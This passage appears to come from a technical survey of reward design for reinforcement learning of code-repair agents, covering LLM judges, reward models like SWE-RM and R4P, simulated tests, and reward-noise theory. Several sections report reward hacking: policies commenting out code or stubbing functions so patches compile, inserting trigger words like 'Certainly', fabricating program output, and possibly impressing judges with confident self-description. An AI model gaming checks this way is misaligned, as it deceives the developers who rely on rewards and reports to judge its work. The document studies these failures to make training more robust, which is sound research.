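A judge can also be combined with a lightweight check that runs something. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fix C and C++ code that no longer compiles. The tasks came from a company's internal build system and had no tests. The median repository has 1,339 source files, and the median fix changes three lines in one file.

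The pipeline first used a language model to delete lines unrelated to the error from the reference patches. It then compiled the result to check that the remaining lines were enough, and went back to the developer's full patch if they weren't. This addresses the problem of unrelated edits in reference patches, at least where a compiler can confirm the trimmed version.

The reward has three levels:

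- 0 if the code does not compile.
- 0.5 if it compiles but the judge, Kimi-K2.5, finds that the patch is not functionally equivalent to the reference.
- 1 if it compiles and the judge finds it equivalent.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on 1,110 tasks, with eight rollouts per task, and evaluated it on 400 others. Success in the table means that the code compiles and the judge accepts the patch:

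| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% |
| 1 for compiling and equivalent, otherwise 0 | 47.5% |
| Three levels | 48.0% |
| Three levels, plus scores for single steps | 53.0% |

(Their headline figure for the last model is 53.5%, from the full course of training.)

Li and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for any patch that compiled. The share of compiling patches rose sharply early in training and then fell, while the success rate stagnated or dropped slightly. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking. A patch can compile even if it only comments out the offending line, replaces a function with an empty stub or returns early, and GRPO then ranks these shortcuts as high as real fixes.

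The three-level reward doesn't entirely remove the incentive to take shortcuts. In a group without a correct repair, a shortcut scores 0.5 and a patch that doesn't compile scores 0. If two of the eight patches are shortcuts, each gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as under the compile-only reward. The incentive disappears only when enough patches earn the full reward to raise the group's average above 0.5. CodeRL's four-level reward had a similar weakness.

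Li and colleagues argue that the middle level is still needed because it gives the policy something to learn from while full successes are rare. Their comparison is a weak test of this. The run without the middle level started from a model that had already trained with it for 239 steps, and the two runs ended only 0.5 points apart, or two tasks out of 400. However, the share of patches that compiled fell from 87.8% to 84.3% in the run without the middle level.

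Nearly ten points of the improvement came with the three-level reward, and the other five came from a second use of the judge. Kimi-K2.5 also rated every tool call in a rollout between 0 and 1, with low ratings for steps such as reopening a file the agent had already read. The ratings shift the weight of the update towards the useful steps of a good rollout and the useless steps of a bad one, without changing the rollout's reward. The average number of steps fell from 23.5 to 17.0. The model trained with step ratings solved 36 tasks that the model without them failed, and failed 16 that the other solved, so the gain is unlikely to be evaluation noise.

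### How accurate are equivalence judges?

Kimi-K2.5 judged the patches for both the reward and the evaluation in that study, so a model could have scored well by learning to write incorrect patches that Kimi-K2.5 accepted. Li and colleagues therefore had people check 400 compiling patches, 100 from each of the four trained models. Kimi-K2.5 had accepted half of the 400 and rejected the rest. Two annotators who knew the build system labelled each patch without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settled disagreements.

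| | Humans: equivalent | Humans: not equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: equivalent | 176 | 24 |
| Judge: not equivalent | 16 | 184 |

The judge agreed with the final human label in 90% of cases, close to the 93% agreement between the two annotators. Of the patches it accepted, 12% were wrong, and of those it rejected, 8% were right. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated share of the best model's repairs that are correct by human standards from 53% to about 50%, and the share without step ratings from 48% to about 45%. Most of the improvement from step ratings therefore remains.

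All 16 wrongly rejected patches were correct fixes that looked different from the developer's. Ten did the same thing in another place or form, and six fixed the bug in a different way. Although instructed to ignore style and wording, the judge evidently kept some of a text matcher's bias toward patches that resemble the developer's. It is much less biased than SWE-RL's character matcher would be, but a policy could still gain a little reward by imitating the developer.

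These conditions are favourable for a judge because the fixes are tiny, the references contain almost nothing irrelevant, and patches that don't compile have already been removed. Agreement may well be lower on features that span several files.

### Reward models that don't need a reference patch

SWE-RM, from Shum and colleagues, reads a complete rollout with all its tool calls and outputs, followed by the final patch. It then answers whether the agent resolved the issue. Its score compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

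$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

To train SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 rollouts from three models on four public task collections and kept about 100,000. They labeled the rollouts by running the fail-to-pass tests. They removed tasks that no rollout had solved, since these often have unfair tests or issues that are too vague. SWE-RM has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, and it accepts up to 256,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could have scored only 12.5% of the rollouts.

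Researchers usually evaluate such models by letting them pick the best of several attempts. With 32 attempts per task, SWE-RM raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. But Shum and colleagues found that success at picking doesn't guarantee success in training. They compared two early reward models, each trained on 20,000 rollouts:

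| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved to unsolved rollouts in its training data | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Gain from picking the best attempt | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Effect as a reward | steady improvement | collapse |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen solved rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen unsolved one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To compute the calibration error, Shum and colleagues sorted the rollouts into ten bins by score. They measured the gap between the average score and the share of solved rollouts in each bin, then averaged the gaps, weighted by bin size. If the average score in a bin is 0.9 but only 60% of its rollouts were solved, the gap is 0.3.

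Picking the best rollout depends only on which one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning uses every score in the group, so ranking the other rollouts badly also harms training.

Shum and colleagues argue that both ranking and calibration matter. The case for calibration is weaker than it looks, because their training method normalises rewards within each group, as GRPO does. Adding 0.2 to every score or halving every score would worsen a reward model's calibration but leave the advantages unchanged. Calibration errors can do harm if they distort the gaps between rollouts of the same task. Since model B was worse on both measures, the experiment doesn't show which one caused the collapse.

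The final SWE-RM has an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 and a calibration error of 0.05 to 0.08, depending on which agent produced the rollouts. The AUC is computed over rollouts from all 500 tasks together, so part of it could come from recognising easy tasks. That wouldn't help within a GRPO group, where every rollout attempts the same task. The gain from using SWE-RM to pick among attempts at the same task is better evidence that it can distinguish good rollouts from bad ones.

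Rollouts differ between agents, which may limit a reward model trained on them. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, instead built a judge called R4P that takes only the issue and the patches as input. It reasons about four patches at once and lists the ones it judges correct. The training data came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made six attempts at each of 2,438 SWE-Gym issues. About 30% of the 14,628 patches passed the tests, and the team discarded some of the failures to balance the data. They trained R4P with GRPO, using the share of its four verdicts that matched the test results as the reward.

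A model that judges patches in groups can compare them. If one patch writes `dict.value` where another writes `dict.get(value, None)`, the difference can make a mistake easier to notice. Patches that edit different places also show the judge more of the project. When Xu and colleagues had models judge one patch at a time, the models accepted too many wrong ones, and reinforcement learning on single patches was unstable.

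They tested R4P on 1,340 patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, about half of them correct:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Groups with all four verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, before training | 61.9% | 18.5% |
| o3 | 71.5% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 34.6% |
| R4P | 72.2% | 41.8% |

R4P made a 32-billion-parameter model about as accurate as the leading models of mid-2025. But its accuracy was only 72%, where guessing would get about 50%, so 28% of its verdicts were wrong. The equivalence judge in the compile-fix study reached 90%. Having the reference patch probably explains much of that gap, but not all of it, because the tasks are different.

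Even so, R4P's verdicts were good enough to train on. Xu and colleagues used them as the only reward for an agent based on Qwen3-32B, which could search and edit code but not run it. Training for 300 steps on 4,578 R2E-Gym issues, without that collection's containers, raised the agent's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 10 points to 26.2%. Using R4P to choose among 16 patches raised it to 32.8%. R4P took less than a second per patch on two GPUs, while running the tests for a reference patch took 50 seconds on average on a 64-core server.

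### Predicting the test results

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) replaces the container with language models. An ordinary file system handles reading and editing files, since neither requires the project to be installed. When the agent tries to run a program, one model predicts the output, including any error messages. When the agent submits its patch, a second model reads the patch and the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, writes a simulated test report, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

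Both models also receive the reference patch and a stronger model's analysis of the bug. The agent never sees either, although the simulated outputs could contain hints from them. Sun and colleagues trained the two models on records of agents working in real containers.

The second model's task is hard because a single failed test makes the reward 0, and the model has to work out how an edit affects distant parts of the code. Since it writes a report first, people can at least inspect its verdict, which they couldn't do with a bare probability.

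Qwen2.5-Coder-32B resolved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before training, 52.0% after fine-tuning on rollouts from the simulated environment, and 55.0% after reinforcement learning with the simulated reward. Nearly all of its improvement therefore came from fine-tuning. For the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reinforcement learning raised the rate from 25.6% to 30.0%. Using the model that judges patches to pick the best of eight attempts raised the larger model's rate to 68.2%.

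A simulator can handle projects that won't install, but it needs test code as input, so it can't handle most pull requests, which come without tests.

### Tests or a judge, from the same starting model

The most direct comparison comes from the SWE-RM experiments. Shum and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with four rewards: the fail-to-pass tests, SWE-RM's score, a combination of the two, and the score of a weak reward model trained on only 5,000 rollouts. Each update used 64 tasks with 16 rollouts each, drawn from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench. The combined reward is

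$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \text{score} & \text{if the patch passes the tests} \\ -0.5 + \text{score} & \text{if the agent did not finish} \\ \text{score} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On SWE-bench Verified, the combined reward reached 54.8% and the tests alone 51.8%. SWE-RM's score alone led to faster progress at first but weaker results later in training. The same models' resolve rates on four other benchmarks, the last of which covers work in a command line, were as follows:

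| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Weak reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests on these benchmarks, and combining the two did best on all of them. Scores with the weak reward model were 46% to 64% of those in the other rows, which shows how much the quality of the judge matters.

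The combination probably helps because it provides a signal even when all 16 patches fail or all 16 pass. In those groups, the policy can't learn anything from the test reward alone, but the combined reward still favours the rollouts that SWE-RM scores higher. In mixed groups, a passing patch never scores below a failing one, since passing patches score at least 1 and failing ones at most 1.

This result supports learned rewards, but it doesn't show that trainers can do without tests, because SWE-RM learned from about 100,000 rollouts labelled by running tests. Its training data also included the two collections that supplied the reinforcement learning tasks, so it was judging work on familiar kinds of projects. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about projects where nobody can run tests, which is where a judge would be most useful. The test reward was also weaker than usual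 because it left out the pass-to-pass tests, which check for damage to existing features. As far as the published results show, there was one run per reward.

A comparison across two studies seems to favor test rewards over judges. DeepSWE and the agent trained with R4P both started from Qwen3-32B and trained on R2E-Gym issues. DeepSWE, which used test rewards, gained 19 points on SWE-bench Verified, while the agent trained with R4P gained 10. But DeepSWE could also run code while it worked, which the other agent could not, so the reward may explain only part of the difference.

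Sun and colleagues describe their results with simulated tests as comparable to or better than training with real execution. Because much of SWE-World's improvement came from fine-tuning, their claim is mainly about simulated environments as a source of examples to imitate.

### How a policy could exploit a judge

A judge's mistakes become a problem for training when they follow a pattern that the policy can find. Of the 24 patches that the judge wrongly accepted in the audit by Li and colleagues, 11 made the error message go away without repairing its cause, six used a blunt workaround such as disabling a warning, and seven changed unrelated behaviour, for example by adding a different fallback. The first two groups resemble the shortcuts that the compile-only reward encourages. A policy that learned which patches of these kinds the judge accepts would earn the full reward of 1 for producing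 them.

The audit found no sign that this happened in their training. The judge wrongly accepted five of 50 patches from the final model and six of 50 from the model trained without step ratings. It also agreed with humans about as often overall on patches from the compile-only model, which had never trained against the judge. But with five errors in 50 patches, the true rate could be from about 4% to 21%, so the audit could easily have missed a moderate increase.

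R4P's errors also look like ones a policy could learn to exploit, because they are stable. When Xu and colleagues collected 32 verdicts on each patch, R4P gave the same answer every time for 88.8% of the patches. They consider this an advantage because it makes rewards reproducible. But when R4P is wrong about a patch, it is usually wrong every time, so averaging repeated verdicts won't help, and a policy that finds a bad patch R4P accepts will be rewarded for it consistently.

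Judging patches in groups may be less reliable during training than it was when R4P was tested. R4P's accuracy approached 90% when the patches in a group were very similar, but those patches came from four different agents, and a fix that independent agents arrive at is probably right. In training, one policy writes the whole group and can easily repeat the same mistake in every patch.

A judge that reads the whole rollout, as SWE-RM does, also sees the agent's comments on its own work, so a policy might learn to manipulate the judge by sounding confident or describing checks that prove little. Shum and colleagues don't report such behaviour. A judge that sees only the patch is harder to influence this way, although a policy could still use code comments.

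Xu and colleagues warn that a judge with fixed weights may become less reliable as the policy improves and its patches change. They saw no sign of this in their 300 training steps, during which the resolve rate on real tests rose along with the reward. For longer training, they propose regularly checking the judge on tasks that have good tests and retraining it where its scores disagree with the test results. The combined reward in the SWE-RM experiments provides a more immediate safeguard, because a failing patch that the judge scores too highly still can't outscore a passing patch in its group. In groups where every patch fails, however, the judge's scores alone determine which patches are reinforced.

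## Random and systematic errors in a reward

A reward can mark a correct patch as wrong (a false negative) or a wrong patch as correct (a false positive). The damage to training depends on how often these errors occur and on whether the policy can influence them.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. For example, a test that crashes in one run out of ten, whatever the patch, produces random errors, and their rate stays the same throughout training. A systematic error depends on what the model wrote, so training can change its rate. If a judge accepts every patch that silences an error message, the model can learn to write more such patches, which raises the false-positive rate. If a checker rejects correct answers in a certain format, the model can learn to stop using that format,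 which lowers the false-negative rate.

### Random errors

Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of correct patches that the reward accepts, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of wrong patches that it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the effect of random errors on GRPO depends mainly on the difference:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect reward has a $J$ of 1, and a coin flip has a $J$ of 0. On average, a correct patch earns $J$ more than a wrong one. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$, so in a large group the average advantage of correct patches exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$. In the simplest version of the model, the share $p$ of attempts that are wrong then changes at the rate

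$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. All the other factors are positive as long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. The policy improves if $J$ is above 0 and gets worse if it is below 0.

Suppose the policy solves a task in 25% of its attempts, and the reward accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones. The reward then accepts $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 37.5\%$ of all patches, and $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. The average advantage is $(0.9 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx +1.08$ for correct patches and $-0.36$ for wrong ones. The table compares this case with a perfect reward and with one that is slightly worse than chance:

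| | Perfect | Some errors | Worse than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| FPR | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $J$ | 1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Average advantage if correct | +1.73 | +1.08 | −0.15 |
| Average advantage if wrong | −0.58 | −0.36 | +0.05 |
| $J/\sigma$ | 2.31 | 1.45 | −0.20 |

With some errors in the reward, the policy still improves, but at about 63% of the speed it would with a perfect reward. Rad and colleagues predict that it eventually reaches the same accuracy, provided training doesn't penalise drift from an earlier copy of the model. With such a penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on $J$.

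To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the test verdicts. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates and measured accuracy on 594 other problems, of which the untrained model solved about 12.8%.

| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
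| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes at 0, as predicted. But the models trained with errors were still behind at the end, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have caught up. The collapse at −0.1 may have an additional cause. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which ran past the length limit and scored 0 even when they were on the right track.

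The two settings with a $J$ of 0.3 probably differ because of $\sigma$. Most programs are wrong at first, so accepting 70% of them adds a lot of variation unrelated to correctness. If every problem had a 12.8% success rate, the initial advantage gap in groups of eight would be about 0.60 with these false positives and 0.75 with the false negatives.

It also matters whether errors affect whole groups or individual rollouts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and corrupted 10% of the rewards. The best average test score was 0.891 when they inverted the results of whole groups and 0.864 when they inverted individual rollouts, compared with 0.900 without errors. Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it, but the other groups outweigh it, whereas inverting individual rollouts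 disrupts the ranking within many groups.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent within a group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight answers to the same maths problem, although differences in difficulty between problems may explain part of this.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object to modelling reward errors as random, because most checkers are deterministic and a wrong reference answer stays wrong every time the task comes up. When they trained a model entirely on its own wrong answers to maths problems, accuracy was 8–10% lower than when they trained it on correct answers. Earlier studies reported much smaller losses, but at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in those studies' data were correct.

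### Planting systematic errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues used a task on which they could check every answer exactly and then corrupt the check in a known way. The model had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 updates with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four attempts at each of 64 problems per update. They planted one type of error at a time:

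- Random errors: the checker accepted 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or rejected 20% or 50% of correct ones.
- Format: it rejected correct answers that contained the LaTeX marker for a displayed formula, or, in another run, those that lacked it.
- Language: it rejected correct answers written in English.
- Near-correct answers: it accepted wrong results within 10% or 100% of the right value.
- Trigger words: it accepted any answer containing "Certainly" or, in another run, "python".

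The table shows the percentage of 500 new problems that the models solved in one attempt, according to the exact checker. The language runs were not part of this test.

| Error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random, 50% of wrong answers accepted | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random, 50% of correct answers rejected | 84.1 | 80.0 |
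| Rejected if the marker is present | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejected if the marker is missing | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepted within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepted within 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepted with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepted with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The models first learned to avoid the rejected format and then improved at arithmetic. They did so even under the language rule, which at first rejected almost every correct answer. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

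Rewarding near-correct answers pushed the false-positive rate close to 1 by about step 50. Nearly every attempt then earned the full reward, so learning stopped. The models kept the arithmetic they had already learned, since getting close to the right value doesn't conflict with getting it exactly right.

The "Certainly" run also plateaued, and the model put the word in front of otherwise normal working. In the "python" run, which collapsed, the model wrote Python-like code and made up the output. It answered −33.054 for the sum above, while the correct answer is 79.637.

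These patterns held across three random seeds and in a shorter experiment with OLMo3-32B. Two other training algorithms gave similar results.

### Why the initial error rate didn't predict the outcome

Training collapsed even though the checker's false-positive rate was very low at the start. $J$ could not have predicted this, because only a negative $J$ predicts a collapse. The only planted errors were false positives, so the checker accepted every correct answer and $J$ was $1 - \text{FPR}$, which can't be negative. A $J$ near 0 does fit the plateaus.

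The calculation fails because it treats all wrong answers alike, even though a policy can switch between ways of answering. Suppose 10% of attempts use Python-like code and are always wrong, and the other 90% use ordinary working and are right 20% of the time. The checker accepts every Python attempt but only the correct fifth of the ordinary ones. It therefore accepts about 12% of all wrong answers, which gives a $J$ of 0.88 and looks safe. However, the average advantage is +1.60 for Python and −0.18 for ordinary working. A correct ordinary answer also gets +1.60, but the policy can't yet produce one reliably, while it can easily write Python every time.

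Egashira and colleagues capture this with the conditional advantage of a trigger, the average advantage that outputs containing it would get from an exact checker. A positive value means that these outputs are better than the model's average. They trained OLMo3-7B on about 60 different three-token phrases, rewarding any output that contained the phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
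|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that accompany correct reasoning become more common and cause a plateau. The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was rarer, and the model learned to solve the problems without it. The outcome therefore depended on how often the model already produced the trigger phrase and what else it did in those outputs. An overall error rate doesn't measure either.

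In another experiment, the checker accepted near-correct answers only on one side of the right value. It made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided rule probably taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The effect of a faulty reward also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" and trained normally under the rule involving that word, but it collapsed under most versions of the near-correct rule.

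Using the exact checker in every tenth update made the plateaus temporary, but preventing the collapse required using it in every second update. In most cases, the models still produced the trigger, but alongside correct working.

### What this suggests for code

The experiment used only arithmetic, so applying these results to code is an inference. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. But they found no theory of exploitable errors under GRPO, and no training studies of such errors in long agent tasks.

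A test that requires wording the issue never mentions produces systematic false negatives. For example, a test that checks the exact text of an error message rejects every correct patch that phrases the message differently. The arithmetic models could switch from a rejected format to one that worked for every problem, but the required wording differs from task to task, so a policy usually has to guess it. If no rollout contains the required wording, the policy learns nothing from the task.

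A missing test produces systematic false positives. If no test covers empty input, every patch that crashes on empty input can still pass. The danger is greatest when one shortcut works on many tasks, as "python" did in arithmetic.

In the most direct experiment on code, the model didn't learn to exploit weak tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems, once with the original tests, about three per problem, and once with about a hundred different tests per problem. After 400 updates, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on other problems was only 0.20 points lower than with the larger test suite. Close to half of the rewarded false positives were verifiably wrong programs, yet their share of the rewarded programs didn't grow. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes,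 and Zhang found no sign of a common trick. The result is reassuring for short programs and small models, but an agent working in a repository has many more possible shortcuts.

A weak judge did more damage in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues. When a 4-billion-parameter model predicted the test results, the policy's real score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 0.871. The fall is consistent with the policy learning to trigger a systematic false positive, but Plesner and colleagues did only one run per judge and did not identify a trigger.

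A similarity reward resembles the near-correct rule, since it pays for closeness to the reference whether or not the patch works. This suggests that training could stall once the policy writes plausible near misses. The analogy fails in three respects, however:

- The arithmetic checker gave near misses the full reward, which made all attempts equal. A similarity reward is graded, so the policy keeps learning, though possibly from differences in wording that don't affect whether the patch works.
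- A sum has one right answer, and the checker always accepted it. A similarity reward can score a correct fix below a wrong one, as in the example with `limit`. The near-correct rule could not do that.
- A rough estimate is enough to get within 10% of a sum. Getting close to a reference patch usually requires finding the right file and function, which is a large part of fixing the bug.

The third difference may help explain why SWE-RL's similarity reward did better than exact match. Wei and colleagues did not train the same model with test rewards, so their results can't show whether the model stopped improving earlier than it would have with tests.

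## Tests that reject correct patches and accept wrong ones

The tests for a repository task usually come from the pull request that fixed the issue. Whoever wrote them already knew the fix and mainly wanted to keep others from breaking it later. Such tests can deny reward to a correct patch because they check details the issue never mentions, and they can reward a wrong patch because they miss mistakes the developer didn't make.

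### One wrong reward of each kind

An issue in pandas asks the project to deprecate passing JSON text directly to `read_json`. Users should wrap the text in a `StringIO` object instead. The issue doesn't suggest any wording for the deprecation warning, but the hidden test for this task, pandas-53409, accepts only the developers' wording, which includes the sentence "To read from a literal string, wrap it in a 'StringIO' object."

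Zhang and colleagues found this task while auditing SWE-Gym for *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*. In one GRPO group of eight rollouts, every patch added a warning. Two used the developers' sentence for the warning and passed, while four others failed only the test that checks the wording. Under standard GRPO, the two passing patches get an advantage of +1.73 and those four get −0.58. The policy had no access to the test, so it presumably reproduced the sentence from pandas code in its earlier training data, and the update rewards this. In six groups for this task, 15 rollouts failed only this test, and 11 passed once the researchers removed the check on the wording.

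A similarity reward would have the same problem, because it also gives the highest score to the developers' exact words. A judge that ignores wording could avoid it.

The tests for another pandas task, pandas-50796, accepted wrong patches. One patch ignored the `into` argument, which lets a caller choose the type of dictionary that pandas returns. Someone who asks for an `OrderedDict` would presumably get an ordinary `dict`. The code had handled the argument correctly before the patch, but none of the task's tests covered it. Zhang and colleagues collected six different passing patches for this task, and five were wrong.

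### How the SWE-Gym audit worked

SWE-Gym has 2,438 tasks, and 2,265 of them were usable and not duplicates. Zhang and colleagues audited these with two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. To find tests that reject correct patches, they proceeded as follows:

1. Both models read every assertion (a single check) in the fail-to-pass tests, along with the issue, the reference patch and the relevant code. They flag an assertion if it might reject a correct patch. They don't know how often the policy solves the task.
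2. For each flagged assertion, a coding agent writes an alternative fix that follows the issue but differs from the reference patch in the flagged detail.
3. The agent runs the tests on this fix. The task counts as flawed only if the tests reject the fix and the model considers it a reasonable reading of the issue.
4. If the two models disagree or are unsure, they review each other's fixes and debate. This happened for 374 tasks and cleared 171 of them.

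Running the alternative fix proves that the tests reject it. Whether it is a reasonable fix is still a model's opinion.

The team looked for wrong patches among 1,854 different patches by the untrained 9-billion-parameter model that had passed the tests. The two auditing models labelled each patch without seeing the reference patch or the tests. A patch counted as wrong only if both models labelled it incorrect and a script confirmed it. The script had to give the same output on the original code and on the reference solution, but a different output on the patch. This method finds only patches that break something that used to work, so it misses patches that fix the issue incompletely.

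Two of the researchers then checked a sample by hand, without knowing the audit's verdicts:

| Item | Number checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged assertions | 45 | both researchers agreed that the issue and code leave the detail open in 33 |
| Unflagged assertions | 30 | one researcher found 3 that leave it open, the other 1 |
| Passing patches labelled wrong | 15 | one researcher found 10 wrong, the other 12 |
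| Passing patches labelled correct | 15 | each found 1 wrong |

### What the audit found

Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects some correct fix. The two models agreed on 963 of these. About half of the verdicts involve behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices are each a factor in about a fifth of the verdicts.

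The audit classified 26.1% of the passing patches as wrong. If the hand-checked sample is representative, the true share is about 17% to 21%, excluding incomplete fixes that the method can't detect. The audit was inconclusive for another 37.3% of the passing patches, including 172 that both models labeled incorrect but no script confirmed as wrong.

Tests that reject correct fixes are concentrated in the tasks that the untrained model never solved in eight attempts. Zhang and colleagues compared these with the tasks it solved one to seven times, and the difference persisted under stricter definitions and under labels that human annotators had given the tasks in an earlier study:

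| How a flawed task is identified | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Audit verdict | 74% | 20% |
| Audit verdict, only where both models agree | 68% | 13% |
| Human labels from the earlier study | 61% | 21% |

A task with no successes is more likely to have a faulty test than to be just hard. More attempts help distinguish the two. When the model made 16 more attempts at each never-solved task with a larger budget, 79% of the tasks it still never solved were flawed, compared with 34% of those it solved at least once. Flawed tasks may explain why Together AI gained little from SWE-Gym when it trained DeepSWE, since often no rollout in a group solved the task. These results also weaken the case for keeping tasks with zero passes in the hope that they are just hard.

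The best evidence for the verdicts comes from repairing the tasks. In one task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, removing a permission that does not exist should raise an error, and the test requires an exact error message that the issue doesn't give. The untrained model failed all eight attempts. After the researchers added one sentence with the message, it succeeded in seven of eight. Across 154 repaired tasks, the average number of passes in eight attempts rose by 2.1, while 92 unedited tasks showed no change when measured again.

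Only 184 of the 588 attempted repairs passed the team's checks, which included making sure the added text didn't give away the solution. The released collection, SWE-Gym-Verified, has 1,087 tasks.

### Training on audited tasks

To see whether these errors matter for training, Zhang and colleagues built sets of 512 tasks each. The original and audited sets are about equally difficult and share 314 tasks. In a filtered set, the researchers replaced the original set's 77 never-solved tasks with tasks the model sometimes solved. The last set consists of the audited tasks with extra tests against wrong patches. They trained Qwen3.5-9B three times on each set, for 80 updates, and picked the best checkpoint of each run on 100 separate tasks. The table shows average pass@1 and the standard deviation between runs:

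| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 (638 tasks) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original | 60.2 ± 2.1 | 53.5 ± 2.1 | +1.4 |
| Original, filtered by pass rate | 61.3 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 3.0 | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 1.3 | +3.9 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 3.7 | +4.5 |

The audited set beat the original by 2.4 points on Verified and 2.7 on Pro. Averaged over the two benchmarks, all three audited runs gained more than any of the three original runs. If the sets were equally good, this would happen one time in 20. The result is fairly convincing but not conclusive, and it covers only one model and one task collection.

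The difference appeared late in training. On the 100 selection tasks, the runs on the original set peaked at 52.5% after 30 updates and fell to 48.0% by the end, while the runs on the audited set finished at 53.0%. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, but the SWE-Gym tasks have no single format that satisfies every test.

The audited set contains only 42 repaired tasks, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of replacing flawed tasks with sound ones. The gain could have two causes, which the experiment can't separate. The audited set has fewer groups in which the reward favours the wrong patches, and its never-solved tasks are ones the policy can learn to solve.

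### Why filtering by pass rate doesn't help

Many trainers drop tasks that the model never solves. In the original set, this removes 57 of the 142 flawed tasks, which looks like good progress. But GRPO learns only from groups with mixed rewards, and those 57 tasks almost never produce one:

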